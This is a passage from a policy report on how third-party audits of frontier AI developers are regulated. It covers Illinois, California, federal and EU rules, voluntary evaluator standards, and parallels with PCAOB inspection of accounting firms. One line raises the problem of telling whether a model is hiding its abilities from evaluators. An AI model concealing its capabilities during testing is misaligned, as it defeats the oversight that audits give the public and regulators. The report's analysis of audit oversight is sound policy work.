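| New York RAISE Act | 2027 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| EU code of practice | 2025 | General bar on financial dependence | Same general bar | Same general bar | The developer |
| White House accord | 2026 | No reported rule | No reported rule | No reported rule | No reported rule |

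### The Illinois audits

SB 315's audit rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every year, it must also hire an auditor to check whether it has met the Act's requirements, which include following that framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so an honest auditor could report full compliance by a developer that set undemanding limits in its framework and kept to them.

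The Act does not define "financial interest". Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while owning shares in Goodfire. Accenture's position is less clear, because consulting income from Anthropic is not obviously a financial interest "in the other party". If the courts took the phrase to mean only shares and loans, Accenture could audit Anthropic while selling services based on Claude.

The Act requires auditors to disclose how they manage conflicts of interest, and any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on the audit. A firm might argue that it need not disclose a consulting contract, because the contract belongs to the firm rather than to a member of the audit team. The Act also lets an auditor serve the same developer indefinitely, and lets the auditor's staff take jobs with that developer immediately after an audit.

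The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. But the Act exempts any unredacted report in officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

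A developer can also make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and stop them from taking notes or keeping copies. This protects secrets, but anyone who later checks the audit could have little record of what the auditor saw.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the audit rule, and only from developers. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that brings a developer under the rule. An auditor that hid a problem would face no penalty under this Act, though other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply.

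### California's register and designated verifiers

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without joining California's register. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably excludes most tests of what a model can do. A developer can also avoid the rules by not commissioning an audit.

AB 1405's independence rules are broader than those in Illinois. They cover any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement. Accenture would struggle to show that its partnership with Anthropic passes this test. Goodfire could not audit monitoring that it had helped OpenAI build. An auditor also may not assign people to audit work for which they had material responsibility at the developer within the past 12 months.

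Legislators weakened the rule on future jobs before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors only from seeking or accepting a job at the company during the audit, so they may apply the day after it ends.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. If California's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the case to the state accountancy board.

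The agency may investigate other auditors after a complaint. It can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general, but must first give it a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, which matters because a colleague may be the only person who knows that someone softened a finding. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. An inspector could use these records, but the law does not require anyone to examine them without a complaint.

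SB 813 requires the same agency to publish criteria for designated verifiers by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether verifiers manage conflicts of interest and are free of the developer's operational and management control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers. Verifiers will report each year on changes in their funding that affect their independence.

The working groups that advise the agency must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge would be useful, but including them gives companies a say in how the state judges their auditors.

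SB 813 became law in a much-changed form, without the liability shield in its earlier versions, though AI Frontiers described the bill as having failed. One earlier version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle a case, so a lenient audit is less valuable to a developer. Connecticut instead has a pilot in which up to five approved verifiers can issue certificates that help companies in court but do not fully protect them.

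### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national system of licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. The bill, whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could form part of a package ready for a vote in December.

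PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says the bill would require annual third-party audits of frontier developers and set conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. Congress's audit office would monitor whether there were enough verifiers to meet demand. Fathom, which campaigns for this system, says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate in practice.

Losing a licence would be a serious penalty for a specialist firm, so this goes further than Illinois does. But the penalty would apply only if someone discovered that the verifier had missed or hidden a problem. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers.

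The bill could also displace the Illinois audits before they begin. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring frontier safety laws in Illinois, California and New York under federal control. Even if it didn't, the Illinois law lets the state accept compliance with a designated federal law instead, if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits.

### The European code and the White House accord

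The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

The code treats evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control their conclusions. A general test like this can cover unusual conflicts, but it is harder to apply than a ban on owning shares. An evaluator that earns 20% of its income from one developer might consider itself independent, and a critic might disagree. The European Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act, but it does not register evaluators or routinely inspect their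 work.

The White House accord is weaker still. Press accounts of its pledge on outside auditors mention no definition of "independent" and no penalty for breaking it. A company could apparently meet the pledge by hiring an auditor that it also pays large consulting fees.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges. It set five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

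- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and able to speak freely to the developer's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security or intellectual property.
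- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after unflattering findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments.

The condition on funding goes further than any of the enacted laws because it addresses the fear of losing future work, which a ban on contingent fees does not. The letter does not specify who would provide the money, and it leaves developers free to choose their evaluators. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing as individuals. Evaluators would benefit from better terms, but they also know better than most people how the current terms interfere with their work.

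The letter gives the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into specific terms. It cites early adoption by METR in its study of four developers, by Transluce in an evaluation related to mental health, and by SecureBio in its published principles.

Evaluators can adopt AEF-1, but they cannot make developers follow it. SecureBio's test of Astra, for example, was much shorter than the standard suggests. No inspector seems to check whether adopters meet the standard, so readers mostly have to rely on what evaluators disclose.

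In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposed that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

Brundage and his colleagues also proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a short review of particular systems to continuous checks that could detect deception by the developer. Publishing each audit's level would make it harder to present four days of testing as a full audit. Brundage runs an auditing institute, so he has an interest in more audits, but the proposal would also make it easier to criticise weak ones.

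### How regulators inspect financial auditors

American accounting firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before they can audit a listed company. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's completed audits, often the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the audit team. If the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion, the Board describes the failure in a public report without naming the client.

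The Board can fine firms and their staff, bar individuals from auditing listed companies and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating in training exams and false statements to investigators. Listed companies and brokers pay for the Board through a compulsory fee, so its budget does not depend on auditors' approval.

Before Congress created the Board, large accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review shortly after Enron collapsed. AI reviewers might be similarly reluctant to criticise one another, particularly if they share staff, donors and research projects.

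Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. From 2015 to 2017, PCAOB employees and former employees who had joined KPMG gave the firm confidential information about which of its audits the Board would inspect. At least one of the leakers hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over its use of this information and over separate cheating on exams. An agency that inspected AI auditors would need rules on its inspectors' future employment.

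### Does inspection improve audits?

Some countries used to refuse entry to PCAOB inspectors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the Board could inspect with those whose auditors were in countries that kept it out. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern reports and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

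Countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly their own regulators supervised auditors. But auditors did not decide whether their governments let inspectors in, so the results are more convincing than those from comparing firms that volunteered for inspection with firms that refused.

China first gave the Board full access in 2022. Inspectors examined eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found that the auditors lacked sufficient evidence in seven of them. The sample is very small and not random, but it suggests that serious problems can go unnoticed for years without inspection.

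An internal control audit judges whether a company's own checks would catch errors in its accounts. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) examined how accounting firms responded to criticism. They followed the same firms over time and compared those that received more criticism with those that received less.

After inspectors found more failings in a firm's internal control audits, the firm issued more adverse opinions. It issued more of them to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time, so it was not just being harsher on every client. Its audit fees also rose, which suggests that it did more work. Inspections were not random in this study either, but the two studies found improvements in different ways. The Gujarat experiment also found that a system with independent checks produced more honest reports.

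Inspection can reduce the number of auditors. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Those that left tended to be worse auditors, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report from the next auditor. AI has only a few dozen reviewers, so losing even five could leave nobody to assess some risks. An AI regulator might therefore start with light requirements for small specialists.

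PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors often choose risky audits, so the failure rate for all audits is probably lower.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The Board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members. An AI inspectorate could face similar threats if companies that resented its inspections had allies in government.

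### Who could inspect AI auditors?

| Rule | Who can act | Who faces a penalty | Routine inspection of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | Developers | None |
| California AB 1405 | State agency, after a complaint | Auditors | None |
| California SB 813 | State agency | Designated verifiers | Depends on procedures still to come |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Federal government | Developers and verifiers | Unclear |
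| EU code of practice | European Commission, through the AI Act | Developers | None |
| White House accord | No reported legal power | Nobody | None |
| AEF-1 and the open letter | Nobody with legal power | Nobody | None |
| US rules for financial auditors | PCAOB and SEC | Accounting firms and their staff | Every one to three years |

California is closest to having an inspector for AI auditors, because one agency will keep the register, receive complaints and be able to remove auditors. Legislators could make inspection routine by requiring the agency to examine a random sample of the records auditors must already keep.

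Such inspections would make hiding a problem much riskier. In the earlier example, a reviewer that suppressed a finding had a 2% chance of exposure, so honesty was the more profitable choice only if exposure would cost the reviewer at least $20 million. Suppose an inspector re-examines one in five audits and has a 50% chance of noticing the suppression. The chance of exposure rises to about 12%, and the loss needed to make honesty more profitable falls to about $3.4 million. A specialist that could no longer work after losing its registration might lose that much.

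Inspectors would also need standards for judging audits. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these do not explain how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. California requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. Until better standards exist, inspectors could check whether auditors ran the tests they reported and kept honest records, but would find it harder to prove that a reassuring conclusion was unreasonable.

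California plans to charge auditors for the cost of its register. If it added inspections costing $6 million a year and split the bill among 30 auditors, each would pay $200,000 a year, and small ones might leave. Illinois instead charges large developers for the cost of running its law. If five developers split the same bill, each would pay $1.2 million a year, a tiny part of their revenue. Because the fee would be compulsory, paying it would not let a developer choose its inspector.
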